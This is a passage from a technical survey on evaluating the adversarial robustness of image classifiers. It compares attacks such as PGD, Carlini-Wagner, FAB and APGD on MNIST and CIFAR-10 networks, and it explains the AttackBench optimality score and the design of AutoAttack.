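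The region attack reached the lowest accuracy in all 15 traffic-sign settings, though PGD tied with it in four. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner had the smaller mean gap, 0.37 points against 0.60. Each of the 500 images accounts for 0.2 points, so the two attacks differed by about one image per setting, which is too little to rank them.

PGD's gaps on CIFAR-10 were largest at the largest budgets. On the l-infinity-trained network, these were the robust accuracies:

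| l2 budget | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 36.8% | 33.2% |
| 1.0 | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.25 | 32.4% | 12.0% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy barely changed between budgets of 1.0 and 1.25, although Carlini-Wagner had already broken many of the images that survived PGD at 1.0. PGD was failing on roughly the same third of the images whatever the budget. A saturated cross-entropy loss would produce this pattern, but the study did not test for saturation. A tester who had only PGD's curve could have taken the plateau as a warning that the estimate was too high.

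### One network behind the MNIST averages

The l-infinity-trained MNIST network is the one that Mądry and colleagues released with a public challenge to attack it. Its l2 robust accuracy depended enormously on the attack:

| l2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
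| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

Sampling error cannot explain differences this large, since the standard error of a 50-point gap on 500 images is about 2 points.

This one network accounts for most of the MNIST averages. The 15 gaps of PGD with 10,000 starts add up to 151.6 points, and dividing by 15 gives the reported mean of 10.1. The l-infinity-trained network contributes 144.4 of those points. The other ten settings contribute 7.2 points, or 0.7 each. The same calculation for the other attacks gives these mean gaps:

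| Attack | All 15 MNIST settings | l-infinity-trained network | Other two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 23.7 | 60.2 | 5.4 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 10.1 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 16.8 | 45.7 | 2.4 |
| DeepFool | 31.3 | 70.4 | 11.8 |
| Region attack | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On the plain and l2-trained networks, PGD with 10,000 starts was as good as the region attack.

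The failure also reversed the ranking of defences. At a budget of 2.0, DeepFool left the l-infinity-trained network with 91.8% accuracy and the l2-trained one with 79.0%, so the l-infinity-trained network looked more robust. PGD with one start gave the same order, with 81.2% against 69.8%. The region attack gave the opposite order, leaving the l-infinity-trained network with 3.2% and the l2-trained one with 68.0%. PGD with 10,000 starts ranked the two networks correctly at all five budgets but greatly understated the difference between them. Carlini-Wagner ranked them correctly at 2.0 but incorrectly at 2.5 and 3.0.

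### Other attacks on the same network

In the first l2 evaluation of this network, Mądry and colleagues used PGD and concluded that the network kept quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues then found a median l2 perturbation of 1.4, compared with more than 5 in the original evaluation.

Nearly all of that improvement came from a single attack. Schott and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, using only the predicted labels. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 37% under this attack, compared with 88% under an iterative gradient attack, 91% under DeepFool, and 94% under adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Taking the best attack for each image lowered accuracy only from 37% to 35%. Croce and colleagues describe this as the best of 11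 attacks, but it was the best of ten, because Schott and colleagues had designed one of the 11 for a different network and did not run it on this one.

At a budget of 1.5, the region attack lowered the estimate of robust accuracy to 25.8%, which was 49 points below the best baseline but only 9 points below the best figure already published. The gap from the baselines was large because all three follow gradients from the original image or from a random point near it. An older attack that uses only labels had already revealed most of the overestimate.

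Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked the same network again on 500 images with FAB, which AutoAttack later included. Unlike DeepFool, FAB pulls each step towards the original image. After finding an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. With 100 starts, it surpassed the region attack:

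| l2 budget | Region attack | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.6% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| 2.0 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The baselines therefore overestimated robustness by more than the 2019 comparison measured. At a budget of 1.5, the gap for PGD with 10,000 starts grows from 49.0 to 62.6 points. The region attack's gap at that budget becomes 13.6 points, so the original finding that it was always within 5 points of the best result depended on which attacks were compared.

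Brendel and colleagues separately confirmed this with an attack that also starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary. Its median perturbation was 1.15, so robust accuracy at that budget is at most about 50%, whereas PGD with 10,000 starts had left accuracy at 87.8% for a budget of 1.0. DDN, a faster alternative to Carlini-Wagner, reached a median of 1.59. Carlini-Wagner did far worse than both even after extensive tuning, so its poor result in the 2019 comparison was not just due to poorly chosen settings.

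Average distances hide much of this difference because they leave out failed attacks. Croce and Hein report a mean perturbation of 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.12 for FAB, but at a budget of 3.0, Carlini-Wagner left 46.8% of the images correctly classified and FAB left none.

### Training in one norm and attacking in another

Croce and colleagues observed that gradient-based l2 attacks did especially badly on networks trained against l-infinity perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a mechanism by examining an MNIST network that they had trained in the same way. Its first layer had learned threshold filters, which respond to a pixel value x with

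z = max(0, α(x − 0.3)), where α > 0.

Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0). An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise such a pixel only to 0.3, so the filters stay at zero and the attack cannot affect the network through them. An l2 attack with a budget of 2.0 can turn four black pixels fully white, since √4 = 2, which strongly activates the filters. But the filters' gradient is zero for every pixel value up to 0.3, so the attack gets no information about which pixels to raise. This is the same fault as in the one-dimensional example, with the threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

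The mechanism may also explain why 10,000 starts helped PGD so much more at large budgets. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A random point in an l2 ball of radius 2 changes each pixel by about 2/√784, or 0.07, so only about one start in 100 pushes any pixel past 0.3. With a radius of 3, a typical start pushes about two pixels past 0.3. As the budget rose from 2 to 3, accuracy under PGD with 10,000 starts fell from 53.6% to 6.4%, while accuracy under PGD with one start fell only from 81.2% to 65.8%.

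The region attack, the Boundary Attack and the attack by Brendel and colleagues all start from a misclassified image, where the relevant filters are already likely to be active. FAB starts at or near the original image. Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to using only the gradient's direction, not its length. That cannot be the full explanation, because l2 PGD also discards the length. FAB's steps are probably more important. On a nearly flat region, the linearised boundary is far away, so FAB takes a large step past the thresholds and can then move back towards the original image. DeepFool takes a similar step but stops at the first label change.

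*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* adds evidence for the role of threshold filters. In its MNIST networks, having more of these filters correlated strongly with weakness to l1 and l2 attacks that use only labels. Adding l2 attacks to training does not necessarily prevent the problem, since Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together also learned thresholds and masked their gradients. However, a network trained against l2 attacks alone seemed truly robust in l2.

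Results for one network in different norms point the same way. On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 starts in three norms:

| Norm and budget | PGD | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| l2, 2.0 | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| l1, 10 | 70.3% | 2.4% |

PGD was almost as good as the best attack in the norm used for training and failed badly in the other two.

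### Certifiable and larger networks

Croce and colleagues also attacked small networks trained so that a verifier could certify many of their predictions. One training method, MMR, enlarges the linear regions around the training images, and the other, KW, minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, each method produced one network for l2 and one for l-infinity. The attacks used larger budgets than those in l2 training, at which the certificates had left little uncertainty about robust accuracy.

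Averaging each attack's gaps over five l2 budgets gives the following figures for all the MNIST networks, in percentage points:

| MNIST network | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| l2, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| l2, MMR | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| l2, KW | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| l-infinity, adversarial training | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| l-infinity, MMR | 16.1 | 23.3 |
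| l-infinity, KW | 4.2 | 32.8 |

Carlini-Wagner had a mean gap above 20 points on all three l-infinity-trained networks and below 7 points on the other four. The pattern is weaker for PGD, whose gap was smaller on the l-infinity KW network than on the l2 one. These results suggest that, at least for Carlini-Wagner, the problem on MNIST extends beyond the network of Mądry and colleagues. The study did not examine whether the certifiable networks also contain threshold filters.

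The table omits DeepFool because its published figures for the two MMR networks are doubtful. The two networks have identical figures at four of the five budgets. At the fifth, the figures are 64.2% and 46.2%, which looks like a copying error that swapped two digits.

The training norm had no comparable effect on CIFAR-10. On the four certifiable CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with 10,000 starts and Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 iterations were never more than 3 points above the lowest figure. On the main CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's mean gap was 6.9 points after l-infinity training and 7.1 after l2 training. On traffic signs, PGD's mean gap was largest on the plain network, at 5.4 points. Training in one norm and attacking in another is therefore not enough to produce a large overestimate.

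The difference may come from MNIST's pixels. As Schott and colleagues note, they are typically completely black or completely white, so a network loses little information by applying a threshold. Pixels in colour photographs take many intermediate values, so a threshold would discard much more.

The largest networks in the study were two residual networks for CIFAR-10 with nearly 2.9 million units each, one plain and one l-infinity-trained. Croce and colleagues attacked 100 images with DeepFool, the region attack, and PGD from 1,000 starts. They left out Carlini-Wagner because its default settings gave no meaningful results. They also replaced the networks' image normalisation with an affine version, since the region attack requires a piecewise affine network.

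On these networks, accuracy under PGD and under the region attack never differed by more than 3 percentage points, which is three images. At a budget of 1.25, the l-infinity-trained network kept 37% accuracy under DeepFool, 15% under PGD and 12% under the region attack. PGD's curve did not plateau, unlike on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks. The experiment shows that the region attack can run on larger networks, but it used too few images to establish whether PGD or the region attack is stronger.

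### Computation and attack settings

The attacks did not have equal computing time. On 500 images and the plain CIFAR-10 network, using one graphics processor, the running times were:

| Attack | Running time | Time for all five budgets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 18 hours per budget | 90 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 55 hours |
| Region attack, 3 starts | 150 hours | 150 hours |
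| DeepFool | less than a minute | less than a minute |

The region attack took about 18 minutes per image, 1.7 times as long as PGD and 2.7 times as long as Carlini-Wagner. The extra computation could explain gaps of one or two points, such as Carlini-Wagner's mean gap on traffic signs. The comparison cannot show which attack would be strongest if they all ran for the same time.

Computing time does not explain the result on the l-infinity-trained MNIST network. At a budget of 2.0, running Carlini-Wagner for ten times as many iterations lowered accuracy only from 65.2% to 64.4%. In Croce and Hein's later experiments, FAB with ten starts took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images and reduced accuracy to 1.8% at that budget, while Carlini-Wagner took 944 seconds and reduced it only to 64.4%.

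The study used one rule for setting PGD's step size, so its gaps apply to that version of the attack. Croce and Hein later tried step sizes from ε/75 to ε on several networks and found that ε/4, the 2019 rule, worked best on average in l2. They also raised the number of steps from 40 to 150. On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, accuracy under PGD with one start at a budget of 2.0 was then 77.8%, compared with 81.2% in the 2019 study. Too few steps and a step size that works poorly on average are therefore not good explanations for the failure, though a step size chosen for this network alone might have done better.

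On other networks, PGD's settings can account for nearly the entire gap. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with a different loss, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Standard PGD left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million, which leaves every prediction unchanged but prevents the cross-entropy loss from saturating, cut this to 12.9%. Increasing the step size from ε/10 to ε/2 then cut it to 2.5%. Without the rescaling, changing the step size made no difference, so a tester who tuned only the step size would have missed the fault. FAB left 0.3% without either adjustment.

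The 2019 study also covered only l2 attacks, mostly on small networks. Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three norms, with six networks and five budgets per norm. In l-infinity, PGD with 100 starts had a mean gap of 1.85 points and a largest gap of 10.7. In l2, its mean gap was 9.51 points, and Carlini-Wagner's was 9.65. These l2 means fell to 3.54 and 1.44 points without the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, which had also dominated the averages in the 2019 study.

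Croce and Hein also tested three larger networks, ResNet-50s trained on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. In l2, PGD with ten starts gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of 15 settings and was at most 0.6 points above the best attack in the other. One of these networks was trained against l-infinity perturbations, and the MNIST failure did not recur on it. However, the comparison included only PGD, DeepFool and FAB, because the region attack hardly scales to networks of this size and the Carlini-Wagner code was incompatible with them.

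## Comparing attacks at equal cost over all perturbation sizes

In the 2019 comparison by Croce and colleagues, attack runtimes on one network ranged from under a minute to 150 hours, and each gap in robust accuracy was measured at one of five chosen perturbation sizes. Runtime and perturbation size both affect which attack looks strongest, so AttackBench gives every attack the same maximum number of queries and scores it over the whole robustness curve.

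### Crossing curves and unequal cost

One attack can be stronger than another at small perturbation sizes and weaker at large ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why success rates at a single ε cannot rank attacks in general. In its benchmark, on a CIFAR-10 network with the k-winners-take-all defence, DeepFool fooled the network on every image when the l2 distance was unlimited, while Carlini-Wagner left 5.2% of images correctly labelled. Carlini-Wagner was far stronger at the smaller perturbation sizes that matter for this network, so the two attacks' curves of accuracy against perturbation size must cross.

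The curves of two classifiers can also cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with a variant called TRADES on CIFAR-10. Under attack, TRADES was more accurate at an l-infinity budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten l2 budgets, and 17 of them changed rank by at least five places across those budgets. At the usual budget of 0.5, a network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 71.1% accuracy and one trained against three norms kept 58.9%, but the second network was more accurate at larger budgets.

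The other fault is comparing attacks that use different amounts of computation. More steps and restarts usually fool the classifier on more images, so a comparison of 40 steps of one attack with 10,000 restarts of another partly measures how long each one ran. Giving each attack the same number of iterations does not solve this, because some attacks make more queries per iteration than others, and some run restarts or search over their own settings within what looks like a single run.

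### How the benchmark limits and records each attack

Cinà and colleagues put a wrapper around the classifier that saves each attack's best adversarial example and counts the forward and backward passes made for each image. They cap the total at 2,000 passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps of an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step. Once an image reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label on every forward pass and a zero gradient on every backward pass. The attack's unmodified code can then run to its end without crashing, but it makes no further progress.

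Fixed-budget attacks run inside the search over ε described earlier. Other attacks keep their default settings, except for Carlini-Wagner. Most versions of it allow 10,000 iterations for each value of the constant c, so the researchers shortened the search over c and reduced the number of iterations to fit the cap.

Many attacks stop well below the cap. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool used about 160 passes per image in the l2 norm, while several of the strongest attacks used nearly all 2,000. Passes are also an imperfect measure of time. On ImageNet in the l1 norm, APGD used about 1,370 passes and PDPGD used 2,000, but APGD took three times as long.

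The benchmark covers nine networks. Five are for CIFAR-10: an undefended network, one trained to be certifiable, one that uses k-winners-take-all, and two with different forms of adversarial training. The other four are for ImageNet, one undefended and three adversarially trained. The 20 attacks come in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. An attack coded for two norms counts twice. Of the 102 implementations, 6 are for l0 (the number of pixel values changed), 21 for l1, 42 for l2 and 33 for l-infinity. AttackBench's website lists 815 comparisons, but the runs described in the paper add up to 650, with 102 on each CIFAR-10 network and 35 on each ImageNet network.

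### The optimality score

The score compares an attack's robustness curve with that of the per-image reference, which takes the smallest distance any attack in the pool found for each image. Let Rₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy under attack a, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the reference reaches zero. The area under the attack's curve up to that budget is

Aₐ = ∫ Rₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε₀.

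A stronger attack has a smaller area. The area depends on the network too, since a network with higher ordinary accuracy starts its curve higher up. The score therefore measures how much area an attack removes from a box whose height is the clean accuracy R(0), the accuracy without any attack, and whose width is ε₀:

B = R(0) · ε₀.

The box is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded within ε₀. The optimality score on one network is the area the attack removes, divided by the area the reference removes:

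score = (B − Aₐ) / (B − A_ref).

The score for a single network is 1 if the attack matches the reference on every image, and 0 if the attack never succeeds at a budget below ε₀. The global score is the average of these scores over the networks. The published tables give both scores in percent.

The formula printed by Cinà and colleagues mistakenly uses the accuracy at ε₀ as the height of the box, although they describe the height as clean accuracy in the surrounding text. The reference accuracy is zero at ε₀, so the box would have zero area and the ratio would become Aₐ / A_ref, which is never below 1 and grows as the attack gets worse. Scionis and colleagues restate the formula with the accuracy at ε = 0, as above.

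No integration is needed to compute the area. An image with distance d counts as robust at every budget below d, so the area is the average of min(d, ε₀) over all images. Take five images and two attacks, with distances in pixel levels:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (mislabelled from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
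| Image 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Image 5 | none found | 10 | 10 |

At a perturbation budget of 4 levels, attack A leaves 40% accuracy and attack B leaves 80%. At 8 levels, A still leaves 40%, but B leaves 20%. A tester who used only one of these budgets would conclude that A is stronger at 4 levels or that B is stronger at 8.

The reference reaches zero at ε₀ = 10, and clean accuracy is 80%, so the box is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The three areas are:

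A: (0 + 2 + 4 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 5.2
B: (0 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 10) / 5 = 5.4
Reference: (0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 10) / 5 = 4.4

A scores (8 − 5.2) / (8 − 4.4) = 77.8%, and B scores (8 − 5.4) / (8 − 4.4) = 72.2%. A's distance of 12 for image 4 counts the same as its failure on image 5, because A found no adversarial example within ε₀ for either image.

The example also shows a weakness of the score, which is that the image with the largest reference distance sets ε₀ for all the others. Suppose image 5 needs a perturbation of 50 levels instead of 10, and B finds it but A still fails. Then ε₀ is 50, and the scores become 95.7% for A and 96.4% for B. Both scores have risen by about 20 points and their order has reversed, although neither attack's results on the other four images have changed. When a network is very robust on a few images, two attacks can therefore have almost equal scores even if they differ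 greatly at the budgets testers use.

### Scores of the three baselines

The next table gives scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks from the appendix by Cinà and colleagues. It uses the Foolbox version of DeepFool, and the versions of Carlini-Wagner and PGD from whichever library had the highest average score. The last row for each norm shows one of the top-ranked attacks for that norm. The network "Adversarial 1" was trained to generalise to unseen attacks, and "Adversarial 2" was trained with additional generated images.

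| Attack | Undefended | Certifiable | Adversarial 1 | k-winners | Adversarial 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **l2** | | | | | | |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| PGD | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 | 83.0 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| **l-infinity** | | | | | | |
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 |
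| Carlini-Wagner | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| PGD | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Targeted APGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

DeepFool scores low even where it nearly always succeeds. On the k-winners network in l2, it fooled every image after about 100 passes, which is a 100% success rate if distance is ignored. It still scored 0.9 because almost all its adversarial examples lay close to ε₀ or beyond it. These large distances fit the failure described earlier, in which a misleading gradient sends DeepFool far past the nearest boundary.

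In l-infinity, DeepFool did best on the certifiable network. Dong and colleagues found a similar result at a single budget of 8/255, where DeepFool left a certifiable CIFAR-10 network with 32.9% accuracy and the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) left it with 34.3%. DeepFool was clearly weaker on an adversarially trained network, leaving 56.5% accuracy compared with 48.3% for the basic iterative method. Training for certification tends to keep a network close to linear inside the ball, which would suit DeepFool's linear approximation of the decision boundary.

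PGD's average in l-infinity is only 4.4 points below targeted APGD's, so PGD with a search over ε is a fairly good minimum-norm attack in that norm. In l2, its average is 9.9 points below DDN's. Carlini-Wagner scores within two or three points of DDN on the undefended network and on one of the adversarially trained networks, but far below it on the certifiable network. Its l-infinity version is much less dependable, with scores from 0.6 to 94.9.

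Carlini-Wagner scored 0.6 even though it fooled that network on every image, because it did so at distances far larger than the reference. Scionis and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, the usual test budget, for a network trained by the same method. On such a network, the whole scored range can lie below that budget, and an attack with a score near zero could still fool the network on every image at 8/255. The score measures how well an attack estimates minimal perturbations, so a tester who needs robust accuracy at one budget should also check the gap at that budget.

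### The leading attacks

| Norm | Highest score on CIFAR-10 | Highest score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | sigma-zero, 98.4 | sigma-zero, 99.8 |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 |

DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. PDPGD adjusts the weight on misclassification during the run, whereas Carlini-Wagner restarts with a new value of that weight, c. Sigma-zero replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function that has usable gradients. APGD was designed for a fixed perturbation size, but combined with the search over ε it matches or beats most attacks designed to find minimal perturbations.

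No attack reaches 100% in any norm, so even the best attacks miss smaller perturbations that some other attack in the pool finds. A high rank in one norm is a poor predictor of rank in another. For example, PDPGD leads in l1 on CIFAR-10 but scores 39.3 in l0.

The ImageNet scores are higher partly because the networks tested on ImageNet include no certifiable or k-winners network. On the undefended and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, DDN scored between 96.6 and 98.0, close to its ImageNet average of 98.6.

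Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the gradient's length does not determine the length of the step. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few of the best attacks use Adam or momentum. The attacks differ in many other ways, so these patterns suggest what to try in a new attack but don't prove which feature causes the high scores. Some of the benchmark's developers also developed DDN and sigma-zero, though the code is public and anyone can repeat the runs.

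### The same attack in different software

Implementations of the same attack often differ more in score than the leading attacks do. On ImageNet in l2, APGD scored 36.2 in its original code and 95.9 in AdvLib, a library by two of the benchmark's authors. In l-infinity, the scores were 39.1 and 97.0. The original code used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib used the rescaled logit margin. This may explain the gap, since cross-entropy can saturate, but the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. The l2 result is less certain than the l-infinity result because the 36.2 in the paper's text contradicts its table of leading attacks, which lists both versions as performing similarly in l2.

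On CIFAR-10 in l1, the original APGD scored 90.9 and the ART version scored about 26. ART runs five random starts by default, while the original runs one. More starts make an attack stronger in an ordinary evaluation at a single ε, but under the cap they use up passes meant for the search over ε. The search allots about 200 passes to each run. If every run makes five starts of that length, a failed run takes 1,000 passes, and the search ends after trying two values of ε, long before it has narrowed down the distance.

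The baseline attacks also score differently from one library to another. On CIFAR-10 in l2, PGD averaged 83.0 in TorchAttacks and 54.7 in AdvLib, although AdvLib's PGD was the best of all in l-infinity. On the undefended network, Carlini-Wagner scored 96.0 in AdvLib and 65.3 in TorchAttacks. Both versions fooled the network on every image, but TorchAttacks' version used about 400 passes per image and AdvLib's about 2,000. A good score for one attack therefore does not show that the whole library is reliable.

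The number of images processed together can change an attack's result. With batches of 128, TorchAttacks' l-infinity version of APGD stopped after one forward pass and succeeded only on images that the networks already misclassified. With one image at a time, it scored 98.5 on CIFAR-10 and tied for first place. The l2 version also stopped after one pass in the batched runs. Cinà and colleagues found that TorchAttacks' DeepFool could crash on a whole batch because of an index error, and that the original code for the attack by Brendel and colleagues crashed unless every starting point was already misclassified.

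The failed APGD runs also reveal a problem in the published scores. An attack that changes no image removes no area from the box, so its score should be 0. But in the appendix, the l2 run scores 66.2 on the undefended network, and its five CIFAR-10 scores average 63.0, well above DeepFool's 40.6. The scores and rankings of implementations that often fail are therefore unreliable. This problem can affect the table of baselines above much less, because every attack there succeeded on at least 88% of the images on every network.

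### Limits of the ranking

Results with default settings show how well an attack works for someone who installs a library and runs it, but not what the attack could achieve after tuning. For instance, PGD's low l2 score in AdvLib may come from a step size or another default that a tester would normally adjust.

The cap disadvantages attacks that converge slowly. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 400,000 queries per image for one target class, so the benchmark gives their attack 0.5% of its original allowance. With a far larger allowance in the 2019 comparison, Carlini-Wagner had the smallest mean gap on CIFAR-10. The cap evidently does little harm on the undefended network, where the attack scores 96.0 in l2. Its score of 58.2 on the certifiable network could be due to the cap or to a weakness that more queries would not fix, and only a run with a higher cap could distinguish the two.

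Plotting an attack's performance against the computation it uses would show more than testing it at any single cap. For each attack, Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and, separately, against the number of iterations or queries. The second curve shows whether an attack has levelled off or is still improving when it stops. Attacks also vary widely in how much computation they can use. Scionis and colleagues found that some attacks contribute most of what they can to a pool within 100 or 200 queries, so a uniform cap allows them far more queries than necessary.

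The reference depends on the cap as well, because it combines the distances that each attack found within 2,000 passes, and longer runs could find smaller ones. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and such attacks can fail together on the k-winners network. A score of 94.7 on that network therefore shows only that targeted APGD came close to the best attack in the pool.

Like a mean gap, the global score can hide an attack's failure on one network. AdvLib's version of FAB averaged 75.4 in l2, scoring 86.1 or more on four of the CIFAR-10 networks but 1.2 on the k-winners network.

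## Choosing a set of attacks to evaluate a classifier

If a tester runs several attacks that fail for different reasons, one attack can find adversarial examples that another misses, as FAB does on the k-winners network. AutoAttack is the standard set of such attacks. A newer approach chooses the attacks, and the number of queries each one gets, to fit a total query budget. Some defences resist every standard set, and the tester then has to build an attack for that defence.

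### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks and fixed every setting in advance, so that testers have nothing to tune. On each image, AutoAttack runs:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations from one starting point.
2. APGD with the targeted logit-ratio loss, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
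3. Targeted FAB, for 100 iterations towards each of the same nine classes. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, which counts as a success if it is within ε.
4. Square Attack, for up to 5,000 queries. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In practice, the attacks run in this order, and each one runs only on the images for which all previous attacks failed.

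AutoAttack needs about 9,700 queries for an image that survives all four of its attacks, judging by the average query counts that Scionis and colleagues measured. Square Attack accounts for more than half of them. If the first attack succeeds, AutoAttack needs fewer than 200 queries, so it takes longer on robust networks than on weak ones.

Untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB aims at one class at a time, so it needs only the boundary between the true class and the target. Targeting also makes APGD stronger. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of APGD using the ratio loss with five untargeted restarts. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs lowered accuracy further than the untargeted ones, by up to 12.5 points.

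### How APGD sets its step size

Unlike PGD, APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole norm ball, and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Take a projected gradient step of the current size, as in PGD, to reach a point z.
2. Move three quarters of the way to z, add a quarter of the previous move as momentum, and project again.
3. Save the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
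4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
5. After halving, continue from the best point found.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the ball, and the later checkpoints let it refine the best point it has found. The stretches between checkpoints grow in proportion to the length of the run, so the user only has to choose the number of iterations.

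The first rule in step 4 lets APGD escape the kind of cycle in which PGD gets stuck. In the earlier example, PGD alternated between changes of 2 and 4 levels, while the adversarial examples lay around 3. The loss rises on at most half of the steps in such a cycle, so APGD halves its step from 2 levels to 1 and can then reach the adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against l-infinity perturbations. The PGD versions used three step sizes, with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with the logit ratio. The next table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 networks, for APGD and for the PGD version that most often did best:

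| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Logit ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Replacing cross-entropy with either logit loss lowered the average robust accuracy by more than 4 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. A tester with working PGD code therefore gains most by adding a second loss.

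### Why the logit-ratio loss resists rescaling

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The logit-ratio loss avoids this by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

loss = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z_y is the true class's logit, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. With logits of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 it is still −0.5, because the factor of 1,000 cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also changes nothing. Under cross-entropy, the second class's probability falls from about 2% to e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero.

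The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the target's logit Z_t:

loss = −(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)).

Without the fourth logit, the denominator would still be Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎. If the target were the third-largest class, the loss would then be exactly −1 for as long as that order held, and its gradient would be zero. Including the fourth logit avoids this, but it means the formula needs at least four classes. For a two-class network, such as the ballot classifiers described earlier, a tester can use the plain logit margin instead.

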